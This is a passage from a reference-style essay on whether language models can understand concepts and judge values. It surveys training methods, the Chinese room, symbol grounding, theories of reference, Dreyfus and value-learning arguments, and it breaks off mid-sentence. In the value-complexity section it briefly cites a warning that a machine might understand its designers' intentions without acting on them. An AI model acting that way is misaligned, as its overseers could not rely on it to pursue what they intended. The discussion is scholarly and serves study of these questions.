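# Can machines be made to understand concepts and judge values? The claim that no method exists, and how close any research programme is

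## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some scientists and philosophers hold that present AI technology provides no way to build a machine that understands concepts or judges what is worth valuing. In practice they mean language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to make them useful. The doubt is much older than these models. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later took this phrase to express the belief that people really understand the situations they meet, while machines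 lack a human-like understanding of the concepts their builders try to teach them (Mitchell, 2020, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*).

Understanding a concept and judging a value are different abilities, and a machine might have one without the other. People who claim that no method exists can also mean three different things.

### Three readings

The boldest version of the claim is that such a machine is impossible in principle. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) argues that AI machinery "cannot understand anything at all" simply because it computes. Bishop was answering critics such as Judea Pearl, who thought that neural networks fell short because they fit curves to data and do not reason about causes. Bishop held that a machine that did reason about causes would still understand nothing. Better test scores cannot refute this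 position, so a critic would have to find a flaw in the argument.

A more modest version of the claim is that nobody knows how to build understanding or value judgement into a machine on purpose, or how to verify afterwards that it is there. Shani (2026) gives recent evidence for this version in *From Found to Designed*. Shani grants that language models seem to contain a good deal of concept-like structure, but researchers find it by searching the network after training. No engineer designed it, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it is stable or that it matches human concepts. Researchers also lack criteria for distinguishing a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the instrument they use to look for it. Shani does not call this gap permanent, and wants designers to build concepts in, which some have begun to try.

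Something similar happened with values. Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, until recently, many researchers expected moral understanding to require a hand-coded moral theory, a way of learning values from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Then the ordinary training of language models produced at least some moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar count this as a striking success, but it was also a surprise, which makes it harder to say that the field had a method.

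The last version of the claim is that no existing system understands concepts or judges values. Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article from November 2018, said this of the AI of that time. Google Translate had translated "I put the pig in the pen" into French using the word for a writing instrument, and her phone had transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" in a description of a man. Those programs belonged to an earlier generation, but the opinion persists. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested language models on spatial concepts such as direction and distance and found that they still struggle with "genuine concept understanding". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have human-like understanding but accepts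 that they have a functional kind, the ability to use information properly in one task after another.

If a machine that understands is impossible, then nobody has a method for building one and no existing system is one. But the lack of a method or of an existing system would not prove that such a machine is impossible. Training might produce understanding by accident, in a system whose makers could not have specified it and cannot prove it is there. It would then be true that nobody has a method, but false that such a machine is impossible or that no existing system understands. A sound method might also exist on paper before anyone has used it to build such a machine.

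### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and every connection carries a number, its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. During training an algorithm measures how wrong the network's output was on an example and nudges the weights so that the error shrinks, over millions or billions of examples. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the task is to estimate

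P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". To produce a longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network's record of one token draw on other tokens, so that it can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

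Many developers disclose little about how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger model has 32 billion weights. It was trained first on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on smaller collections that favour mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. This took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. This kind of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

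The remaining training took about nine days and began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network is trained on next-token prediction using pairs of prompts and good responses. The developers then gave it pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusted its weights to favour the chosen ones. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes a similar recipe for an earlier model in the family, contrasts this step with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for each output, and training adjusts the system to maximise that reward. With human feedback, a second network trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. Olmo's last step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule can supply the reward, for instance by checking whether the answer to a sum is correct. The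 fine-tuning examples included long worked solutions, and the full sequence produced a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that reasoning models from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

Nobody writes down what "inside" means or what makes a promise binding at any stage of this process. Human values enter through the text, the sample responses and the comparisons between outputs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a network which learned by predicting text can do nothing else. That conclusion overlooks the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Knowing the training objective is not enough to determine whether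 the models understand, so someone has to study the trained network.

### Concepts, values and methods

A concept, such as "haiku" or "inside", is a general notion that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. Conceptual understanding is the ability to define a concept, recognise instances of it, produce them and reason with it, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Someone who understands "haiku" can say what a haiku is, pick one out of a page of verse, write one, and tell whether a given poem would still be one after losing a line. Some authors require more. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mitchell and Krakauer define understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, and concepts as internal models of things in the world or of oneself, so their definition includes a requirement about what is inside the system.

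A value judgement is a decision about what is good, right or worth doing, based on the considerations that bear on it. A value prediction is a correct statement of what people would judge to be good or right, however the answer is reached. A program that stored the results of an opinion survey on ten thousand moral questions and gave the majority's answer to each would predict values very well without making any value judgements. Zhu and Lazar usefully divide the reasoning in value judgement into four steps: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing the considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. A stricter standard would also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that present language models do not meet that standard.

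A method is a procedure that people can write down and follow to produce a stated ability on purpose, with a way to check that it worked. The Olmo recipe is a method for making a language model that scores well on certain tests. Whether it is also a method for producing understanding depends on what understanding is. There is "definitely no consensus" on that, according to Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher quoted in the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Does AI understand?* (2025).

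### What would count as understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, classify the positions in this disagreement without settling it. They note that any claim about understanding relates a system to a target, and that both need to be specified. "Do language models understand language?" could be about transformers in general, one trained model, or a model together with the person prompting it, and it could be about English syntax or the meanings of words. They divide accounts of understanding into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system has inside it, such as a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can also require that the system have the right history, for example real causal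 contact with the target, or the right subjective experience.

Their worked example uses two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of observed distances and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the measured distances.

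On a model-based account, EQUATION has the deeper understanding despite its lower score, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which ability matters. LOOK-UP does better if it is the score on this test, and EQUATION does better if it is the capacity to handle new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres. A table of whole seconds has entries near 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, with nothing in between. Averaging the two would give about 31.9 metres, which is close, but someone would have to add that procedure, and it would not help with times beyond the end of the table.

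Adding a requirement about history could favour LOOK-UP. If its entries came from real measurements, it has a direct causal link to real objects falling through air, and one might credit it with a narrow understanding of those, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. A requirement about experience does not separate the two programs, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

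Both families have a persistent problem. A person's brain might encode Newton's law while the person keeps misapplying it, and few would say that the person understood it, so internal structure alone looks insufficient. Performance is always a finite set of answers, but the ability people want to infer from it is general. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that language on particular occasions.

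A language model may score well on a test without having the ability being tested, because the questions were in its training data or because some superficial pattern happens to track the right answers. It may also have the ability and fail for unrelated reasons. A bar examination is evidence about law students because of what examiners can assume about people who pass. Those assumptions may not hold for GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% by the figure Chen and colleagues cite. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a similar distinction for values, between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. The program with the survey table shows moral performance without moral competence.

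### Four questions for a research programme

Later sections use four questions to assess every research programme aimed at giving machines understanding or the ability to judge values. The questions are this reference's own and follow from the definition of a method above.

1. Is there a specified procedure, one that another team could follow?
2. Has anyone built something with it?
3. Does the result work beyond the cases it was trained on?
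4. Can anyone verify that the result has the ability in question?

LOOK-UP passes the first two and fails the third at 2.5 seconds. EQUATION passes all four, but only for falling objects with negligible air resistance. The fourth is easy because anyone can read its one-line formula. A language model, by contrast, has billions of weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of such models as "poorly understood".

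## Arguments that machines trained on symbols cannot grasp meaning

Some philosophers think a language model grasps no meaning because it is a computer program, or because it learned from text alone. They think we can know this without testing the model or looking inside it. If no program can understand, every research programme that relies on computers will fail, but if the only problem is learning from text alone, engineers can add something besides text.

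### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against all programs comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The slips are questions, though he doesn't know that, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle thought that a computer running a program does exactly what he does in the room, and so understands no more than he does. He later set the argument out in steps:

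1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Understanding requires symbols that mean something (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The room is meant to support the third step. According to the "systems reply", it fails because Searle is only one component. If anything in the story understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then have two systems in his head, and that the English-speaking one's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other fails to understand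 it.

Both sides rely on intuitions about a case far outside anyone's experience. The larger Olmo model needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 32 billion weights to produce one token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about a thousand years per token. It is hard to tell what such a system would understand by imagining oneself inside it.

The "robot reply" is that a computer with cameras and arms could understand, because its symbols would have causal links to things. Searle thought that anyone who made this reply had conceded his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also thought that adding cameras and arms would not help. If he sat inside the robot's head, the camera's output would reach him as more symbols, and he would send back other symbols without knowing that they moved an arm.

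Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have refuted Searle's Chinese room argument. A model assigns each word a long list of numbers, which places it in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. In a toy version with one axis for deadliness and one for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real models use thousands of dimensions. Wright thinks this connects words to meanings, which Searle's rulebook did not do. Models that also process images go further, since they can name an apple in front of a phone's camera.

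But Searle meant his argument to cover any program, and the man in the room could do arithmetic on lists of numbers as well as match shapes. In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people who pass signals to each other as neurons do. The camera example likewise repeats the robot reply. Wright makes more progress by defining understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand something. On that definition, whether a program understands depends on how it processes information internally, which researchers can investigate.

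The Chinese room shows that good answers do not prove understanding, as the LOOK-UP program showed on a smaller scale. But Searle's further conclusion, that no program could ever understand, follows only if one already accepts the third step.

### Bishop's case against all computation

Bishop accepts the Chinese room argument and supports its conclusion with two others. The first comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true. Since a program amounts to a formal system, the mathematician must be doing something that no program does. The usual reply is that the sentence is true only if the system is consistent. Mathematicians have no general way to tell whether a complicated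 system is consistent, so they may be no more able than the program to establish that the sentence is true.

In his other argument, "dancing with pixies", Bishop tries to show that an absurdity follows if running the right program is enough to produce conscious experience. A rock passes through a great many physical states, and with a free choice of labels one can match those states, step by step, to the run of any program. The rock would then have every experience there is. Critics reply that a computer would have behaved differently if its input had been different, whereas the labels on the rock fit only the one run. Bishop answers that things that never happened cannot affect what a system experiences now. Even if he is right, the argument applies to understanding only if understanding requires experience.

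Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, objects to the whole approach. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems, such as the halting problem. Mathematicians agree that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No comparable proof about thinking has won general acceptance.

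This reply works better against the argument from Gödel than against Searle, who granted that a program might produce all the right answers but denied that producing them amounts to understanding. Rapaport points out that a program which writes music in the style of Bach is writing music, not merely simulating it. He and Searle disagree about whether understanding resembles writing music in this respect, and a proof about computability would not settle that disagreement.

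Bishop also objects to neural networks in particular. He says they represent everything as points in a geometrical space, but real things are often too messy or too discrete for that, and he asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" is. But word vectors need only distances, not an ordering, and "shoe" does end up closer to "boot" than to "tree". Bishop adds that a trained network has no internal representation of how its training examples relate to one another, which researchers can check by examining networks.

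### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad made the narrower argument that symbols defined only by other symbols mean nothing to the system that uses them. They have meaning only for people who already know what they stand for. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

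As well as raising this objection, Harnad outlined a method for giving symbols meaning. Some basic symbols would get their meaning from the system's ability to recognise the corresponding things through its senses, and the rest could then get theirs from descriptions. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" as "striped horse" without ever having seen one.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models, by which they meant systems trained only to predict strings of text. They argued that such a system receives only linguistic form, and that meaning is the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that the system has no way to learn meaning, because its training data contain only one side of that relation.

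In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one person in the other's place. It manages small talk well. But when that person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

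Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This weakens the illustration, because the story used a failure to help as the sign of missing meaning, and text alone now seems able to prevent many such failures. It doesn't refute the argument, because the models were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, and Bender and Koller could say that the advice has no meaning for the model.

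### Meaning as a word's role

One reply is that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences, and not mainly from contact with things. The philosopher Ned Block set out this view, called conceptual role semantics, in 1986. Someone who grasps "bachelor", for example, is ready to infer "unmarried" and "man" from it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply the view to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although nobody can point to a clear example of either. The people who wrote the models' training text used words according to their conceptual roles, so the text contains evidence of those roles.

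In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen give a mathematical reason to think that text carries information about meaning. They assume that speakers avoid redundancy, and so seldom add a sentence that already follows from what they have just said. The probabilities of sentence pairs then carry information about which sentences follow from which, and they prove that someone could recover the entailments from a model that had learned those probabilities perfectly. Real models are imperfect and real speakers do repeat themselves, so the proof shows only that text contains more information about meaning than one might expect.

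In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested actual models on colour. They compared the vectors that text-only models assign to colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people. Using two methods, they found a statistically significant match between the two arrangements. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. The quality of the match also depended partly on how people use the words, such as whether a colour word tends to occur in set phrases.

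A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that, although the model may place orange between red and yellow, nothing in that arrangement shows what red looks like. The researchers supplied the link between words and colours. This is a fair limit on the result, but the gap is smaller than Harnad's dictionary example suggested, because once the arrangement is right, linking a few words to actual colours would largely determine which colours the others refer to.

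Millière and Buckner list further difficulties for the role theory. If each meaning depends on the whole network of inferences, any change to the network could change every meaning. It is hard to derive a sentence's truth conditions from inferential roles. Statistical patterns may only imitate these roles, because inferences, unlike correlations, can be correct or incorrect. Block's version also required concepts to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

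### Reference inherited from other speakers

A second reply accepts that words must be linked to things but denies that each speaker has to make the link personally. It draws on work by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. As Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a speaker can use "zebra" to talk about zebras because she belongs to a chain of communication that began with zebras, perhaps before she was born. How she, or a neural network, processes the word does not determine what it refers to.

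*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) develops the point with two cases. In the first, some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. In the second, Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence just after reading it in a very short article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is false, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. The name he uses still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

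Putnam's examples show that this applies to more than names. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she is mistaken. Her word "beech" already refers to beeches, because she defers to people who can tell the difference.

A language model learns from text with the same sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if the model belongs to the speech community, its words refer as Luke's do, whatever experience it lacks. They don't claim to have proved that it belongs. The main objection is that a speaker must intend to use a word as others use it, and Gary Ostertag, among others, doubts that language models can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if such an intention is necessary, it must be slight enough for a small child to have, and they leave open whether a model could have it too. Millière and Buckner report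 two other responses to the objection. Koch (2025) thinks that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue existing usage, and Pepp (2025) thinks that mechanical repetition can pass reference on without any intention.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), require even less for words to have meaning. They argue that generated words can take their meaning from the human text that caused them, much as a copy does, even when a program picks each word by looking up which words tend to follow the last few. They see a difficulty when a model invents a name for something new, such as a part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use to copy.

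The inheritance reply answers the charge that a model's words are mere shapes, but it does much less to show that the model understands them, because understanding a concept takes more than using a word with the right history. Nobody would say that Luke understands who Peano was, and on most accounts a program that only counts word sequences understands nothing, even if its output refers. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model does.

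### Models that see and act

Many current systems no longer fit Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" for systems that may process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as ordinary language. Some developers also train models on video and robot movements. When a model learns to match the word "apple" with photographs of apples, a causal path runs from real apples through a camera to the model's weights, which is roughly what Harnad asked for.

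Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later training on human preferences can give even a text-only model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, not just about which word comes next. This argument is more controversial than the one about training on images, because the preference data are still mostly text and ratings.

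Searle would answer all such additions as he answered the robot reply, by saying that pixels and motor commands are more symbols. Harnad, and Bender and Koller, cannot give this answer, because their arguments concern what is missing from text. They can still ask whether a particular model has enough of the right kind of contact with the world. For example, photographs may ground "striped" quite well but "heavy" or "sour" rather badly.

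Which of these replies succeeds depends largely on what meaning is, and Millière and Buckner find no agreement on that. Philosophers who think meaning comes from a word's history will want to know about the training data, while those who think it comes from inference will ask how the trained model reasons.

### Dreyfus on know-how

Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI from the 1960s onwards for a different reason. He objected to attempts to program intelligence as a large collection of facts and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that everyday understanding rests on skills, which people do not store as facts and rules. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, whereas a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. There is no reason to think that the grandmaster is still applying the beginner's rules unconsciously.

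In one society that Dreyfus describes, returning an identical gift at once is an insult, so the return gift has to be different and come later. People who grew up there know how long to wait without consulting a rule. Any list of rules would need further rules about when each one applied. The more facts a program had, the longer it took to find the relevant ones, whereas people find it easier to pick out what matters as they learn more about a situation.

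The history of rule-based AI supports Dreyfus. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, American Scientist, 2019) recounts that engineers who tried to turn experts' knowledge into programs found that the experts often couldn't state it as rules. Some of the programs were still useful. One that configured computer systems was saving its owner about $25 million a year by 1986. Denning and Lewis conclude that human intelligence is not computable, which this history cannot show. Dreyfus was more careful and acknowledged that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible.

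Dreyfus welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples, as a way to avoid writing down common sense as rules, but he thought they raised another problem. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network may pick one that no person would. He told the story, possibly apocryphal, of an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their bodily structure and concerns, which he considered at least as unlikely as success in writing down common sense.

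Language models have weakened this second argument. One of Dreyfus's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." He thought people work out what "it" refers to by drawing on their ability to imagine wanting things and moving around in the world. Models without bodies now routinely handle such sentences, so they seem to have learned from human writing much of the sense of relevance that Dreyfus attributed to bodies and upbringing. His worry about tanks and shadows is still a good one, because a network's success on familiar cases doesn't show which generalisation it has learned, and only new cases can reveal that.

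### What each argument would rule out

If they are sound, the arguments exclude very different methods.

| Argument | Methods it would rule out | Methods it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room, and Bishop's claim about computation | Everything that consists of running a program, including a program that controls a robot | Machines that understand by some physical process other than computation |
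| Symbol grounding | Systems whose symbols connect only to other symbols | Systems that tie some symbols to things through the senses |
| The octopus | Training on the prediction of text alone | Training that adds images, action or other evidence of what speakers mean |
| Know-how versus rules | Writing common sense down as facts and rules | Learning from examples |
| Dreyfus's argument about generalisation | Learning by systems too unlike people | Learning by systems with enough of people's structure and concerns |

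Only the first row would make all current research programmes hopeless, and even Searle thought that a machine could understand. He regarded the brain as such a machine, and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers would understand too. He could not say what those powers were, so his view offers engineers no procedure to follow.

If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, no test score could show that a research programme had produced understanding, because the room passes every question-and-answer test without understanding anything. Under the other arguments, tests could still be useful, because a system that lacks grounding or has learned the wrong generalisation may fail when it has to apply a concept to something new.

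## Arguments that machines cannot be made to judge values

A machine that knew exactly what a promise is might still be unable to judge when someone should break one. Some critics think no machine could ever make that judgement, because judging takes something other than calculation. Others think the machine would have nowhere to get its values from, because the facts do not contain them, nobody can write them all down, and people's behaviour does not reveal them.

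### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made the best-known case for the difference between judgement and calculation in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's entry on the book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone could eventually program, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and that people should therefore never let them make important decisions.

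Weizenbaum's argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* is mainly about how people should use computers. Lecture notes on the book from the University of St Andrews point out that he attacked some uses of AI, not its possibility. They cite his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. The scientists thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Their mistake shows that people, too, can calculate when they ought to be judging.

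The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction, but applied it to what AI can do, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme as his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He used "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and "judgement" for dispassionate deliberation that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. He wrote in the book that this commitment requires a system to be directed at the world itself, and to distinguish things from its representations of them and the actual from the merely possible. The system also has to care about these differences, because things matter to it.

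Suppose a program sends out ambulances to minimise average waiting time. If its records list a broken-down ambulance as free, the program will send it anyway. A human dispatcher who cares about the patients may notice that the crew has been silent for an hour and call them. Engineers could add a rule about silent crews, but Smith's point is that the program has no concern for the patients that would lead it to look for such problems. He claimed that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to having this concern. His claim is about existing methods, and he did not say that only human beings could have it.

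Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it produces. On this view, the dispatcher's concern consists in the way a patient's danger holds her attention, changes her plans and makes her check doubtful information. A machine whose states played the same role would be concerned too, whatever it was made of.

A functionalist who thinks that a machine cares has to show that its internal states play the right role, not just that it is easy to describe as caring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. This description is useful, but it does not establish what the program is really like.

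The same review observes that moral decisions affect the lives of the people who make them, whereas a language model has no life to be affected. But a court judge with a personal stake in a case is supposed to step aside, and Smith wanted judgement to be dispassionate. His argument requires concern for whoever the decision affects rather than a personal stake, and functionalists can at least say what such concern would consist in.

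Others would reject Smith's standard. Hobbes thought that reasoning was nothing but reckoning. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, so on their view a machine with enough data and a good enough method of calculation might judge better than people do. That reply assumes that utilitarianism is true, which many people deny.

### Facts and values

In the eighteenth century David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose a machine has every fact about two patients who need the last bed in an intensive care unit, including their ages, their chances of survival and when they arrived. These facts alone do not imply that either patient should get the bed. The machine also needs a premise such as that doctors should save whoever is more likely to survive,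 or that they should treat people in order of arrival. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory that would supply such premises, so programmers have no agreed theory to implement.

Doctors allocate beds without an agreed moral theory. They learn to do this from examples, arguments and colleagues who correct them, and a machine might learn in a similar way. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies to people as much as to machines, and people still make value judgements, so the gap does not make such judgements impossible.

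The gap does show that values have to come from somewhere other than the facts. A machine can learn that most doctors would give the bed to the patient who is more likely to survive, because that is a fact about doctors. But it needs a further premise to conclude that it should do the same. Developers supply this premise, often without stating it, when they choose whose judgements to train a machine on.

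People can judge values without a theory, but that does not give engineers a procedure. The best-known account of how people reason about morality is John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. It does not specify which to change when they conflict, so two people could follow it carefully and end up with different moral views.

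### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that human values are too complex to reduce to a short rule and that leaving out even one could be disastrous. For example, a machine with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. His colleague Nate Soares concluded in *The Value Learning Problem* that designers should have machines learn values from examples instead of trying to write them all down. Soares also warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

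Learning from examples runs into what *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more things than they ever show. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. A music service can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like by comparing the listener with millions of others. That technique fails for outcomes that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe, because nobody has reacted to them yet.

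De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem has a solution, because people value many things for the sake of other things. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. De Font-Reaulx expresses this kind of inference in a formula. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ),

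where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each impact is the expected value of some further outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o does not happen.

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 2%. The expected value is −2 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so being vaccinated has an impact of 8. If she mildly dislikes injections, with r = −1, its total value to her is 7. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to get vaccinated. A machine that knew her basic values and her beliefs could work out that she wants the vaccination without having seen her get one.

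This makes the problem of complex values look less hopeless, because a machine could derive many values from a smaller number of basic ones. But it would still have to learn the basic values and the beliefs, and inferring them from what people do is risky. For example, Miriam might get vaccinated only because her employer insists on it.

Language models now predict many human value judgements well, although nobody wrote a list of values for them. This undermines the assumption that a machine can have information about human values only if someone can write the values down.

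Predicting a value is still different from being moved by it. Con artists need to know what their victims care about, and they use that knowledge against them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also reports Haas and colleagues' worry that a model may be able to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. Such a model might correctly predict what a pacifist and a general would each say about a war, but its predictions would not show which of them it would side with if it had to act.

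Developers can connect a model's predictions to its actions by training or instructing it to do what it predicts people would approve of. A functionalist could then say that the predicted values motivate the machine if they guide its behaviour reliably enough. Others will say that only the aim of matching people's approval motivates it, but on either view complexity is no longer the obstacle.

### What behaviour leaves open

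Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows everything that person would ever do.

They describe a person using three mathematical objects. The reward function R represents what the person wants, by giving a number to each action in each situation. The policy π specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner p turns wants into actions, and includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. These are related by

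p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R, but does not know the planner p that maps R to π. This is like trying to find two numbers from their sum alone, where the first could be anything because some second number will make up the difference. Likewise, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores R and always outputs π satisfies the equation.

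Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Call him Sam. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for three explanations that fit any behaviour at all, and in Sam's case they come out like this:

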